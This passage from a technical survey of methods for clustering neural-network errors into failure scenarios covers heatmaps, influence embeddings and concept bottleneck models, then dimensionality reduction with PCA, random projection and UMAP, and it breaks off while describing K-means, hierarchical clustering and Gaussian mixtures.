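$$d_L(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(\tilde H^a_{ij} - \tilde H^b_{ij}\right)^2}.$$

These calculations take a lot of computing power. The eighth layer of the head-pose network has heatmaps with 169 by 256 entries, and the network's 1,580 errors form about 1.2 million pairs, so this layer alone requires about 54 billion squared differences. Attaoui and colleagues also point out that only a few neurons may matter for a given error. The many tiny differences among the other neurons can add up and make the clusters less distinct.

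HUDD clusters the images separately for every layer and keeps the result from the layer with the lowest score

$$\mathrm{WICD}(L) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{|C_j|}{|C|}\,\mathrm{ICD}(C_j),$$

where $K$ is the number of clusters, $\mathrm{ICD}(C_j)$ is the average distance between pairs of images in cluster $j$, and $|C_j|/|C|$ is that cluster's share of all the errors. Fahmy and colleagues intend this score to favour layers with tight clusters, but it has two biases. Dividing by $K$ rewards a layer for having more clusters. A layer with 20 clusters and a weighted average distance of 6 scores 0.3, which beats the 0.4 of a layer with 10 clusters and an average distance of 4. Distances also grow with the number of entries, and the rescaling doesn't correct for that. If typical entries differ by 0.1, two heatmaps are about 21 apart in the eighth layer but only 6.4 apart in the tenth, which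 has 4,096 entries.

Clustering by heatmap can nevertheless reveal groups of errors that the predicted labels don't show. For the gaze network, one cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, some classified as "top centre" and others as "top left". Other images classified as "top centre" went into a separate cluster of eyes looking close to the border with "top right". Fahmy and colleagues prefer heatmaps from internal layers because these layers tend to filter out irrelevant parts of the image, such as the background.

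Heatmaps work poorly for failures caused by conditions that affect the whole image, such as blur, noise and darkness, because a heatmap records which parts of an image drove the output. Attaoui and colleagues describe two blurred faces, one with a shadow over the mouth and the other with a shadow over the eyes. The network may respond to different parts of each face, so the two images can fall into different clusters even though blur caused both failures. Heatmaps are better suited to failures that arise from the network's existing weaknesses. On failures already present in the test sets, the pipeline with the highest purity used HUDD's heatmaps.

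### Influence embeddings

Errors can also be grouped by the training examples behind them. Wang and colleagues call their method InfEmbed. It starts from *influence functions*, which estimate how the loss on a test example $z$ would change if someone removed a training example $z'$ and trained the model again. Up to a constant factor, the estimate is

$$I(z', z) = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

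The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ describes how the loss on $z$ changes when the model's parameters change slightly, and the matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that $z'$ helps the model with $z$, and a negative value means that it hurts.

Calculating this number for every training example gives a long list that serves as an explanation of the prediction. Wang and colleagues define two errors as having the same cause if their lists are similar. This is unusually precise for this literature, but it locates causes only in the training data. It would be impractical to cluster the lists directly, since a model trained on a million images would give each test example a million numbers. InfEmbed therefore approximates $H^{-1}$ by $M\lambda^{-1}M^{\top}$, where $M$ has few columns and $\lambda$ is a small diagonal matrix, and gives each example the vector

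$$\mu(z) = \lambda^{-1/2} M^{\top} \nabla L(z).$$

The dot product of $\mu(z')$ and $\mu(z)$ is then the approximate influence. The vectors usually have 100 numbers, and InfEmbed groups them with K-means. Wang and colleagues prove that test examples with similar vectors have similar lists of influences. The reverse doesn't hold, so errors with the same cause under their definition can end up in different clusters.

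The connection with labels is easiest to see when InfEmbed uses only the gradients of the last layer. Without the correction by $H^{-1}$, the similarity of two examples is then

$$(y-p)^{\top}(y'-p') \; x^{\top}x',$$

where $x$ is the last layer's features, $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities, and $y$ has a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. Suppose a classifier gives a cat a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat". The first product is 1.62 for two such mistakes, 0.81 if the second cat is mistaken for a frog with the same confidence, and −1.62 if a dog is mistaken for a cat. InfEmbed thus groups errors by label without Domino's weight $\gamma$. The drawback is the same as with added class labels: photographs that failed because of darkness can end up in different clusters.

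Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino on the 1,235 models of a benchmark with known slices. Each cell of the table shows the share of the ten highest-ranked samples that belonged to the known slice, first for InfEmbed and then for Domino.

| Data | Rare group | Correlated property | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.65 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.60 |
| Medical images | 0.57 / 0.39 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.58 |
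| Medical time series | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.81 / 0.90 |

On a second benchmark, in which models had to detect squares in synthetic images, InfEmbed found 91 per cent of the known weaknesses and PlaneSpot found 85 per cent. But 15 per cent of InfEmbed's discoveries were false, compared with 7 per cent of PlaneSpot's. Replacing K-means with either of two other clustering algorithms changed InfEmbed's discovery rate by at most two percentage points, so its advantage seems to come mostly from the features.

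InfEmbed can also list the training examples that most harmed the model's predictions on a cluster, which Wang and colleagues call the cluster's *opponents*. One cluster from an ImageNet classifier contained misclassified images of vine snakes and analogue clocks. Its opponents came from various classes, but all of them contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. An extractor that describes only the overall image would probably not have grouped the snakes with the clocks.

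Influence embeddings can reveal a failure caused by something missing from the input. Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or blur to all the training X-rays from one age group and left the test X-rays unchanged. The model learned to rely on the mark and often failed on test images from that age group, which had no mark. These images looked ordinary, so features of the images alone would explain little of the failure, but around 80 per cent of the opponents were training images with the mark. An engineer still has to notice what the opponents share, and the method needs access to the training data and the model's gradients.

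### Concept predictions

CB-SLICE, Konforti and colleagues' method, uses human-readable features. It works on a *concept bottleneck model*, a classifier with two parts. The first part estimates the probability that each concept on a list is present, such as "medium size" or "lake background" in a bird photograph. The second part predicts the class from these probabilities alone. An engineer can change a concept's value by hand and see how the prediction changes.

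CB-SLICE first looks for the concepts that have the most effect on the misclassified samples. If $\hat c_i$ is the predicted probability of concept $i$ and $\hat y$ is the predicted distribution over classes, the concept's score for a sample is

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D(\hat y_{c_i=0} \,\Vert\, \hat y) + \hat c_i\, D(\hat y_{c_i=1} \,\Vert\, \hat y).$$

Here $\hat y_{c_i=0}$ is the prediction after setting the concept to "absent", $\hat y_{c_i=1}$ is the prediction after setting it to "present", and $D$ measures the difference between two distributions. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the errors in each true class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts.

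The second step clusters the mispredicted samples by these concepts. CB-SLICE converts every probability $\hat c$ to $\log(\hat c/(1-\hat c))$ and fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the results. During fitting, it trains two small classifiers on each sample's cluster membership, one to predict the sample's true concepts and the other to predict its predicted concepts. Their errors count towards the total loss, which favours clusters whose members share true concepts and the same mistakes about them.

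Finally, CB-SLICE changes one concept at a time and measures how much each change affects a sample's cluster membership. The concepts with the largest effects become the cluster's keywords, each marked as correctly or incorrectly predicted by the model.

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four benchmarks. In the first three, the model learns a misleading association between a class and a background or personal attribute. In the fourth, MNIST-Sum, the task is to add two handwritten digits, and the team made some digit pairs misleading or rare in the training data. The table gives results for models that learned the concepts first and the classes afterwards. The first number in each cell is the share of the ten highest-ranked samples that belonged to the known slice, and the second is the same share for the whole matched cluster.

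| Benchmark | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.11 / 0.03 |
| CelebA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.17 / 0.13 |
| MetaShift | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.21 / 0.16 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.08 |

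These results make CB-SLICE look better than it is, for two reasons. In all four benchmarks, its list of concepts included the properties behind the known slices, such as the background in Waterbirds and hair colour in CelebA. In real use, the cause of the errors may not be on the list, and CB-SLICE then has no feature for it. It also clusters only errors, so correctly classified samples can't dilute its clusters, which Konforti and colleagues consider a likely reason for its lead.

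The keywords can show which part of the model went wrong. In one MNIST-Sum cluster, the model had misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and therefore answered 5 instead of 6. The first part of the model made that mistake, and more examples of unusual 3s might correct it. In another cluster, the model got both concepts right, reading each digit as a 1, but still gave the wrong sum. Nine out of ten pairs of 1s in the training data were red, but the pairs in this cluster were not. The second part of the model failed because it had rarely encountered pairs of 1s in other colours.

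CB-SLICE requires a concept bottleneck model. An engineer with an ordinary network must first label the data with concepts and train such a model, possibly on top of the existing network. The resulting clusters are little help in understanding the original network's faults unless the new model fails for the same reasons.

### Written descriptions of failures

A language model may make the same mistake, such as converting a unit incorrectly, on a question about train journeys and one about the price of flour. ProbeLLM adds a written description of each error to the prompt before computing features, but researchers can also group the descriptions alone.

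*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) uses a language model to describe failures on reasoning problems. The model compares the incorrect reasoning with a reference solution, finds the steps where they diverge, and writes a short description that includes the affected part of the reasoning, the relevant piece of the input and a suspected cause. Yang then merges descriptions with similar meanings into a small set of failure types.

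Such descriptions can capture mistakes that share no vocabulary or subject, but they also introduce errors. If the language model writes "misread the question" for many different failures, those failures will form one cluster. Two descriptions of the same mistake may also differ so much in wording or detail that they end up in separate clusters. Yang notes that models often produce their written reasoning as a justification after the fact, so even an accurate summary of it may miss the real cause. Comparing the reasoning with a correct solution shows where the text went wrong, but the model's actual error may lie elsewhere.

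### Features of the input and features of the processing

Features from a pretrained network or an autoencoder describe the input, so the tested classifier affects the clusters only by determining which inputs count as errors. Two classifiers that failed on the same 400 frames would get the same clusters, even if one had too few dark images in its training set and the other had a defective output layer. A cluster of dark frames is therefore evidence that the classifier fails on some dark frames, but it does not show what goes wrong inside the classifier.

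Hidden layers, heatmaps, influence embeddings and concept predictions describe the model's processing, so clusters built from them are evidence of which inputs the model processed similarly, but they don't prove that this processing caused the errors. If many correctly classified samples have the same hidden features as a cluster of errors, something else must explain why only some of them failed. Concept predictions allow a more direct test, because an engineer can correct a concept by hand and check whether the predicted class becomes correct.

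The two kinds of features can give different clusters for the same errors without either being wrong. Features from a pretrained network may group all the blurred faces together, while heatmaps may divide them by the part of the face that most influenced the classifier's output. The first result would help an engineer who can replace the camera, and the second might help one who has to retrain the classifier. Written descriptions can cover the input, the processing or both, but the causes they name are hypotheses generated by another model and need testing.

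## Reducing the number of dimensions

Most pipelines reduce the number of dimensions in the feature vectors before clustering, partly to save computing time and partly because many clustering algorithms do badly with hundreds or thousands of numbers per sample. But this reduction can erase a failure scenario or produce clusters that don't exist in the original features.

### Distances and density with many features

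Distances between random points become more alike as the number of features grows. Suppose every feature is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With two features, the standard deviation of the distance between two samples is 48 per cent of the average distance. With VGG-16's 512 features it is 2.6 per cent, and with ResNet-50's 2,048 it is 1.3 per cent, so a sample's nearest neighbour is not much closer than its farthest.

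This is a problem for DBSCAN, in which a region is dense if enough samples lie within a fixed radius of one another. In the example with 512 features, a radius 10 per cent below the average distance contains almost no other samples, and a radius 10 per cent above it contains nearly all of them. The samples are also sparse. Splitting the range of each of only ten features in half gives 1,024 boxes, more than the driver-monitoring classifier's 400 errors could fill.

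Real features are correlated and real samples aren't random, so the problem is usually milder. Herrmann, Kazempour and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning*, argue that the result about distances is irrelevant when the data contain well-separated clusters. They drew 1,500 points from three clusters whose centres differed slightly in every feature. DBSCAN failed almost completely with 100 features and did better with 1,000, because the gap between clusters grew faster than the random variation in distances. With 100 features, the average squared distance between points in neighbouring clusters is 25 more than the average within a cluster, which is less than the standard deviation of 28. With 1,000 features, the difference is 250 and the standard deviation is 89.

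Extra features help clustering if they differ between clusters, but irrelevant ones harm it. DBSCAN did much worse when Herrmann and colleagues added 1,000 random features to three informative ones. Features from a pretrained network are probably closer to the irrelevant kind, since most of them describe things unrelated to the failures.

### The radio-receiver experiment

Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*. They studied a neural network that recovers transmitted bits from a radio signal, and ran HDBSCAN on a layer's activations for 40,000 simulated signals without first reducing the number of dimensions. Every run that finished marked all the samples as noise, and another run had produced nothing after two weeks.

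Tuononen and colleagues think the number of dimensions is the likely cause. Their vectors were far longer than usual, with about 21,500 numbers per signal in one layer and 86,000 in another. In a test on ResNet-50 that was closer to ordinary practice, they averaged each channel over the image, which gave 1,024 or 2,048 numbers. HDBSCAN with previously recommended settings still left 73 to 95 per cent of the images unclustered.

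The number of dimensions can't fully explain why HDBSCAN leaves so many samples unclustered. The receiver's output block has only eight channels, so averaging should leave eight numbers per signal, yet HDBSCAN left more than 30,000 of the 40,000 signals unclustered there too. The team found no strong cluster structure in the receiver's activations. The signals formed a continuum, ordered by signal strength relative to noise. If the samples contain no clusters, reducing the dimensions can't reveal any, but it may produce artificial ones.

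### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the directions in which the samples differ most. It subtracts the average vector $\bar x$ from every sample and takes the direction of greatest variance as the first component. The second component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. If the columns of $W$ are the first $k$ directions, each of length 1, the short vector for a sample $x$ is

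$$z = W^{\top}(x - \bar x).$$

Engineers often choose $k$ to retain a fixed share of the total variance. *TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) gives 90 per cent as an example. The number of samples also limits $k$, since 400 errors can't yield more than 399 components.

PCA can move samples closer together but never further apart:

$$\lVert z_a - z_b \rVert \le \lVert x_a - x_b \rVert.$$

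Two clusters may therefore merge, but if the short vectors of two samples are far apart, so are their original features.

The main weakness of PCA is that it uses variance as a measure of importance. If a condition shifts a share $p$ of the samples by a distance $\delta$ in some direction, it adds $p(1-p)\delta^2$ to the variance in that direction. Darkness in half of the errors adds $0.25\,\delta^2$, while darkness in 20 of 400 errors adds only $0.0475\,\delta^2$. The rare condition has to shift its samples more than twice as far to add the same variance. PCA may therefore discard the direction that distinguishes a small failure scenario and keep one that reflects the colour of the seats.

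### Gaussian random projection

Random projection multiplies every feature vector by a matrix $R$ of random numbers:

$$z = Rx.$$

The matrix has $k$ rows, and its entries come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/k$. It doesn't depend on the data, so this method has no bias against rare scenarios. Squared distances stay the same on average, with a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/k}$, which is 9 per cent for 256 dimensions and 45 per cent for ten.

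The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives the number of dimensions that keeps all pairwise distances within a chosen error. For 10,000 samples and an error of 20 per cent, Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, put it at 1,842 or more, which matches the formula $8 \ln n / \varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $\varepsilon$ the error. For 400 samples and the same error, the formula gives 1,198, which is more than VGG-16 has before any reduction. But the lemma covers the worst case for every pair, and clusters can stay intact even when a few distances have much larger errors.

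Random projection roughly preserves distances, so distances that were too similar before projection remain too similar afterward. It makes clustering faster, but there is little reason to expect clearer clusters.

### How UMAP works

UMAP is designed to preserve each sample's neighbours rather than all distances. It is in the same family as t-SNE, an older method that researchers mostly use for plotting. Herrmann and colleagues describe UMAP in two steps.

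The first step builds a graph that links every sample to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The link from sample $i$ to neighbour $j$ has the weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\ d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance in the original features and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour, whose link therefore has a weight of 1. UMAP chooses $\sigma_i$ so that each sample's weights add up to $\log_2 k$. The weight from $i$ to $j$ can differ from the weight from $j$ to $i$, so UMAP combines them:

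$$v_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji} - w_{ij}w_{ji}.$$

The second step gives every sample a short vector $y_i$ and adjusts these vectors until their similarities resemble the weights in the graph. The similarity of two short vectors is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + a\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^{2b}},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$, and UMAP minimises

$$\sum_{i \ne j} v_{ij}\log\frac{v_{ij}}{s_{ij}} + (1-v_{ij})\log\frac{1-v_{ij}}{1-s_{ij}}.$$

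The first term pulls linked samples together and the second pushes unlinked samples apart. The optimisation involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can give different layouts.

Three settings matter most:

- `n_neighbors` is the $k$ of the graph. Small values bring out fine groups and can break up larger ones, while large values blur small groups. If a failure scenario has eight samples and `n_neighbors` is 15, each of them has at least seven links to samples outside the scenario.
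- `min_dist` controls how closely UMAP may pack neighbouring samples. Lower values give tighter clumps, which suits clustering, and higher values make plots easier to read.
- The output dimension is two for a plot but can be higher for clustering. On one artificial dataset, Herrmann and colleagues found that two interlocking spirals ended up almost touching in two dimensions, while three dimensions allowed DBSCAN to separate every cluster. Tuononen and colleagues cite advice from two of UMAP's developers to use between 4 and 10, and no more than `n_neighbors`.

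UMAP preserves which points belong to a cluster much better than it preserves how the clusters are arranged. When Herrmann and colleagues applied it to three spheres nested inside one another, it separated them cleanly, but the nesting disappeared and the spheres' relative positions changed from one layout to another. So if the sunglasses cluster appears next to the dark-cabin cluster in a UMAP plot, that doesn't mean the two are related.

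### Density-based clustering after UMAP

UMAP removes most differences in density in its first step. Suppose a sample in a crowded region has neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, and one in a sparse region has neighbours at 10, 20 and 30. With $k = 3$, UMAP gives the neighbours weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17 in both cases. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings using the distortions package* lists the failure to capture variations in density among the reasons UMAP and t-SNE are controversial.

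DBSCAN and HDBSCAN look for dense regions, and they can work well after UMAP even though UMAP evens out differences in density. DBSCAN uses a single radius for the whole dataset, so it works poorly when some clusters are denser than others. UMAP makes the densities more even and leaves empty space between groups, so one radius may suit all of them. The dense regions that DBSCAN then finds are groups of mutual neighbours, which may have been loosely scattered in the original features.

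UMAP also makes noise points harder to recognise. It gives every sample a link of weight 1 to its nearest neighbour, however far away that is, which pulls isolated samples towards the clusters. Herrmann and colleagues found in tests that UMAP moved outliers and scattered noise into nearby clusters, where they were unrecognisable, and suggest looking for outliers before applying it. This seems wise for failure analysis, because a one-off error inside a cluster makes the cluster's theme harder to identify.

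### The case for UMAP before clustering

UMAP's developers conjectured that it might help density-based clustering, and Herrmann and colleagues tried to show that it does. Their smallest example has two groups of three objects, with one pair across the groups at a distance of exactly 0.75. DBSCAN merges everything into one cluster at a radius of 0.75, but at 0.74 it finds the first group and marks the whole second group as noise. After UMAP with $k = 3$, any radius from 0.70 to 6.76 gave the right answer on average over 25 runs.

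The effect on real data was often large. Herrmann and colleagues scored each clustering with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true classes and around 0 for chance agreement. On 70,000 handwritten digits, DBSCAN scored 0.00 alone and 0.90 after UMAP with ten neighbours. On 176 wine samples, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.81.

These are the best scores over many radii. An engineer without true labels couldn't tell which radius gave the best score, although UMAP did make the choice less critical. One exception was the iris data, where the score fell from 0.75 to 0.70 with five neighbours.

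A more serious doubt is that mispredicted samples may not resemble handwritten digits, most of which clearly belong to one class. Mispredicted samples often lie near the border between classes, and failure scenarios may well blend into one another, since a face can be half in shadow. Herrmann and colleagues warn that UMAP tends to separate two groups joined by a thin bridge of points and leaves strongly overlapping groups mixed. Their results support using UMAP when distinct groups exist but DBSCAN has trouble separating them, and an engineer usually doesn't know in advance whether this is the case.

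### The case against

Chari and Pachter studied single-cell genomics data, where each sample is a cell and the features record its genes' activity. Biologists routinely reduce such data to two dimensions. Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after the reduction. The average dissimilarity between the two sets was above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours in common.

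Losing neighbours does not always harm clustering. If all 30 neighbours of a frame of a driver in sunglasses were replaced by other frames of drivers in sunglasses, the frame could still end up in the right cluster. PCA with two dimensions sometimes preserved even fewer neighbours than UMAP, and PCA with 50 dimensions also lost many.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, make a similar objection. They accept that UMAP and t-SNE don't preserve distances, but argue that the plots contain useful biological information, based on better measures of how well the plots preserve neighbourhoods and classes.

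In another test, more directly relevant to clustering, Chari and Pachter predicted each cell's type or experimental condition from its 50 nearest neighbours. The predictions were consistently worse in two dimensions than in higher-dimensional versions of the data. This is a good reason not to cluster on a two-dimensional plot just because it already exists, but the test provides little evidence about UMAP with ten dimensions.

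They also fitted UMAP to cell data and then used the fitted model to place points drawn uniformly at random. The random points took on a structure like that of the cells. This matters when assigning new images to old failure clusters, as HUDD does when it selects images for retraining. UMAP may place an image of an entirely new kind in an existing cluster because the fitted layout has no other place for it. PCA is safer for this purpose because it applies the same linear formula to every new image, but it can still hide new features that lie in the directions it dropped.

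### False gaps and false fragments

t-SNE can create clusters that don't exist, which may be worse for an engineer than distorted distances. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) show how this happens. They ran t-SNE on two overlapping groups of points and froze the layout. They then added one point and moved it in a straight line from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. About halfway, moving the point by 1 per cent of the line made its best position in the layout jump from one group to the other, although the original points had no gap there. Intermediate samples therefore have to go to one side or the other, which makes the groups look more distinct than they are.

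Liu and colleagues describe a second fault, in which a layout breaks into many small pieces at arbitrary places. This happens when the setting that roughly corresponds to the number of neighbours is too low. PCA has neither fault, because a small change in a sample always produces a small change in its short vector.

One of their experiments closely resembles failure clustering. They used an image classifier, ResNet-18, to extract features from ordinary photographs and from pictures of textures, which the classifier hadn't been trained on. t-SNE placed some of the textures inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and cars, even though their original features had resembled both the photographs and the other textures. It could hide a new failure scenario inside a familiar cluster in the same way.

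Most of this evidence concerns t-SNE, though Liu and colleagues report similar patterns for related methods. The receiver study provides some evidence about UMAP. Without UMAP, HDBSCAN grouped about 19,000 signals from one layer into 139 clusters, some of which corresponded to very strong or very weak signals. After UMAP reduced the data to five dimensions, HDBSCAN grouped about 24,000 signals into 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Tuononen and colleagues suspect that UMAP split continuous data into separate groups.

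The number of clusters also varied erratically with the minimum cluster size. In another layer, again with five dimensions, HDBSCAN found 218 clusters with a minimum size of 13, two with 15, and 142 with 17. Computing a quality score on the shortened vectors does little to guard against false clusters, because gaps between clusters raise the score even if the reduction created them.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reviewed work in biology, chemistry, physics and business, and found that researchers use plots of dimension-reduced data both to form and to confirm hypotheses, in ways that may lead to spurious interpretations. In failure analysis, such confirmation can easily become circular. If HDBSCAN finds clusters in UMAP's output, a UMAP plot will show them as separate groups. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises against accepting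 any insight from UMAP without an experiment.

The papers on the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. UMAP can be good for proposing clusters, especially when DBSCAN finds no clusters in the original features, but its output is poor evidence that those clusters exist.

### PlaneSpot and SpotCheck

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tested how much a method can find after reducing the features to only two dimensions. Their method, PlaneSpot, handles one class at a time:

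1. Take the features of all images in the class, right and wrong, from the tested model's last layer before the output.
2. Reduce them to two dimensions with scvis, which combines t-SNE with an autoencoder, and rescale both to run from 0 to 1.
3. Add the model's confidence in the correct class as a third number, multiplied by a weight.
4. Fit a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, with a statistical criterion to choose how many.
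5. Rank the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

To measure the results, the team built SpotCheck, the synthetic square-detection benchmark on which InfEmbed later did well. They deliberately mislabelled every training image that had a certain combination of properties, such as a striped orange square on a noisy background. The model then failed on images with that combination and almost no others, so the team knew every error slice in advance. A slice counted as found if the clusters that drew at least 80 per cent of their images from it together contained at least 80 per cent of the slice.

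Across 100 models with one to three slices each, PlaneSpot found an average of 88 per cent of the slices. Spotlight found 79 per cent, Domino found 64 per cent, and Singla and colleagues' decision-tree method, Barlow, found 43 per cent. Only 2 per cent of the clusters PlaneSpot reported were false. On real photographs, with a more lenient threshold of 50 per cent, PlaneSpot still led, with 48 per cent to Domino's 38. All four methods did worse on models with more slices, often because they merged several slices into one cluster.

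Plumb and colleagues also replaced scvis with other dimensionality reduction methods. The table gives the share of slices found with each, on a separate set of 50 SpotCheck models.

| Reduction | Dimensions | SpotCheck | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| scvis | 2 | 85% | 48% |
| scvis | 4 | 86% | – |
| scvis | 8 | 66% | – |
| scvis | 16 | 53% | – |
| t-SNE | 2 | 86% | 48% |
| PCA | 2 | 70% | 33% |

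The nonlinear methods beat PCA when all had two dimensions, which is a harsh limit for PCA. The team didn't test UMAP, PCA with more components, or PlaneSpot without any reduction. The decline at 8 and 16 dimensions may not mean that extra dimensions hurt in general. With more dimensions, a mixture model has to estimate more parameters from the same images, and a single confidence value counts for less among 16 other numbers than among two.

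Confidence seems to matter more than the choice of reduction. On the 20 models used for tuning, PlaneSpot found 95 per cent of the slices with the best weight on confidence and 57 per cent with a weight of zero. SpotCheck probably exaggerates this benefit, because its models fail on nearly every image in a slice and hardly any outside, so low confidence marks the slice almost perfectly. Confidence would also help less in a pipeline that clusters only errors, because it is low for most of them. Still, the results show that clustering after a drastic reduction can find most slices despite the distortions that Chari and Pachter measured, at least when the slices are as distinct as these.

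### Checks to run

The simplest check is to repeat the reduction with several random seeds. Cluster numbers change between runs, so the engineer should match each cluster to the one that shares the most samples with it. Suppose the sunglasses cluster has 62 frames, and its best match in a second run contains 58 of them plus four others. The two clusters then share 58 of their 66 distinct frames, or 88 per cent, which suggests that the cluster is stable. If the best match shares only 20 frames, the cluster is probably an artefact of the reduction.

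Changing the settings is a stricter test. An engineer could try `n_neighbors` at 5, 10, 15 and 30, each with two, five and ten output dimensions, and note which clusters keep appearing. Some variation is reasonable, since a larger neighbourhood should merge small groups. A jump from 218 clusters to two and back, as in the receiver study, is a sign that the number of clusters means very little. It is also worth repeating the analysis with PCA, because a cluster that appears with both methods is more credible, though one that PCA misses may still be real.

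Stable clusters can still be artefacts, because UMAP may split a continuum at a similar place every time. The engineer should therefore use the original features to find the nearest neighbours, for example ten, of each frame in a cluster. For the 62 sunglasses frames among 400 errors, about 1.5 of the ten would be in the same cluster by chance. An average of eight would strongly support the cluster. The test is fair because UMAP builds its graph from these same neighbours. The engineer should also check the frames near the gap between two clusters. If many of their neighbours lie on the other side, the gap probably comes from the layout.

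Liu and colleagues offer a more formal version of this check. Their *perturbation score* measures how far a sample moves in the layout after a moderate change to its features, and high scores mark samples near a false gap. In three clusters that had absorbed texture images, a texture image scored higher than an ordinary photograph about 75 per cent of the time. A second measure, the *singularity score*, helps detect small false fragments.

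De Vita and colleagues' tool trains a neural network on the inputs themselves to tell the members of two clusters apart. It uses the network's accuracy to choose among combinations of reduction and clustering methods. Low accuracy suggests that the clusters have no recognisable difference. But the network can be accurate even when the clusters aren't separate groups. If UMAP cuts a continuous range of brightness in half, for example, a network will easily distinguish the darker half from the brighter one.

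The engineer can also check the whole pipeline by running it on data that can't contain clusters. To make such data, the engineer shuffles each feature separately across the 400 errors, which keeps each feature's values but destroys the relations between features. If the pipeline finds eight clusters in the shuffled data and nine in the real data, there is little reason to trust the nine.

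## Choosing a clustering algorithm and its settings

Every clustering algorithm is based on assumptions about what a cluster looks like, and it will usually return clusters even when the failures don't fit those assumptions. The choice of algorithm matters even for eight points on a line: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 8. Most people would see a group of three, a group of four and one stray point, but some of the algorithms below group the points differently.

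### K-means

K-means requires the number of clusters, K, in advance. It works in four steps:

1. Place K centres, usually on randomly chosen samples.
2. Assign every sample to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no sample changes cluster.

Neither of the repeated steps can increase the squared error, which is the sum of the squared distances between the samples $x$ and their nearest centres $c$:

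$$\mathrm{SSE} = \sum_x \min_c \lVert x - c\rVert^2.$$

Because the distances are squared, a few distant samples can dominate the result. With K = 2, the lowest possible error for the eight points is 16.75, reached by giving the point 8 its own cluster and merging the two real groups. Separating the first three points from the rest gives a higher error of 17.95. With K = 3, the best solution keeps both groups, puts 8 in its own cluster and has an error of 0.28.

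K-means doesn't always find the best solution. If the three centres start at 0, 0.2 and 3.0, it stops with the clusters {0}, {0.2, 0.4} and a third containing all the other points, with an error of 17.89. Engineers therefore run it from many starting positions and keep the result with the lowest error.

The border between two K-means clusters lies halfway between their centres, so a broad cluster can lose its outer samples to a compact neighbour. Every cluster is also convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its members never passes through another cluster's region. Ester, Kriegel and colleagues (1996), in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise*, call this convexity very restrictive. If frames of a slowly turning head form a curved band in the feature space, K-means may cut the band into pieces. K-means also always returns K clusters,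 which Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, describes as a false suggestion of success.

### Hierarchical agglomerative clustering

HUDD uses agglomerative clustering, which starts with every sample in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The merges form a tree, and the engineer cuts the tree at some height to get the final clusters.

The result depends on the *linkage*, the rule for measuring the distance between two clusters. Single linkage uses the closest pair of samples, complete linkage the farthest pair, and average linkage the mean over all pairs. Ward's linkage merges the two clusters whose merger increases the squared error least. On the eight points, all four rules merge the two real groups before adding the point 8. Cutting the tree into two clusters therefore repeats the mistake of K-means, while cutting it into three gives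 the right groups.

Attaoui and colleagues criticise HUDD's hierarchical clustering for finding only spherical clusters, which is roughly true of Ward's and complete linkage. Single linkage can follow a curved band of any length, but it can also join two failure scenarios that are connected only by a thin chain of intermediate images.

Choosing where to cut is difficult with any linkage, because a low cut may split one scenario and a high cut may merge two others. Attaoui and colleagues later left agglomerative clustering out of their comparison of pipelines because it had a much lower Silhouette score on the head-pose errors. This is weak evidence against it, since they tried it on only one network and Silhouette favours compact, well-separated clusters.

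### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture describes each cluster as a bell-shaped distribution with a weight $\pi_j$, a centre $\mu_j$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_j$, which records how far the cluster extends in each direction. The fitting procedure first calculates how likely sample $i$ is to belong to cluster $j$:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\pi_j\,N(x_i \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}{\sum_l \pi_l\,N(x_i \mid \mu_l, \Sigma_l)},$$

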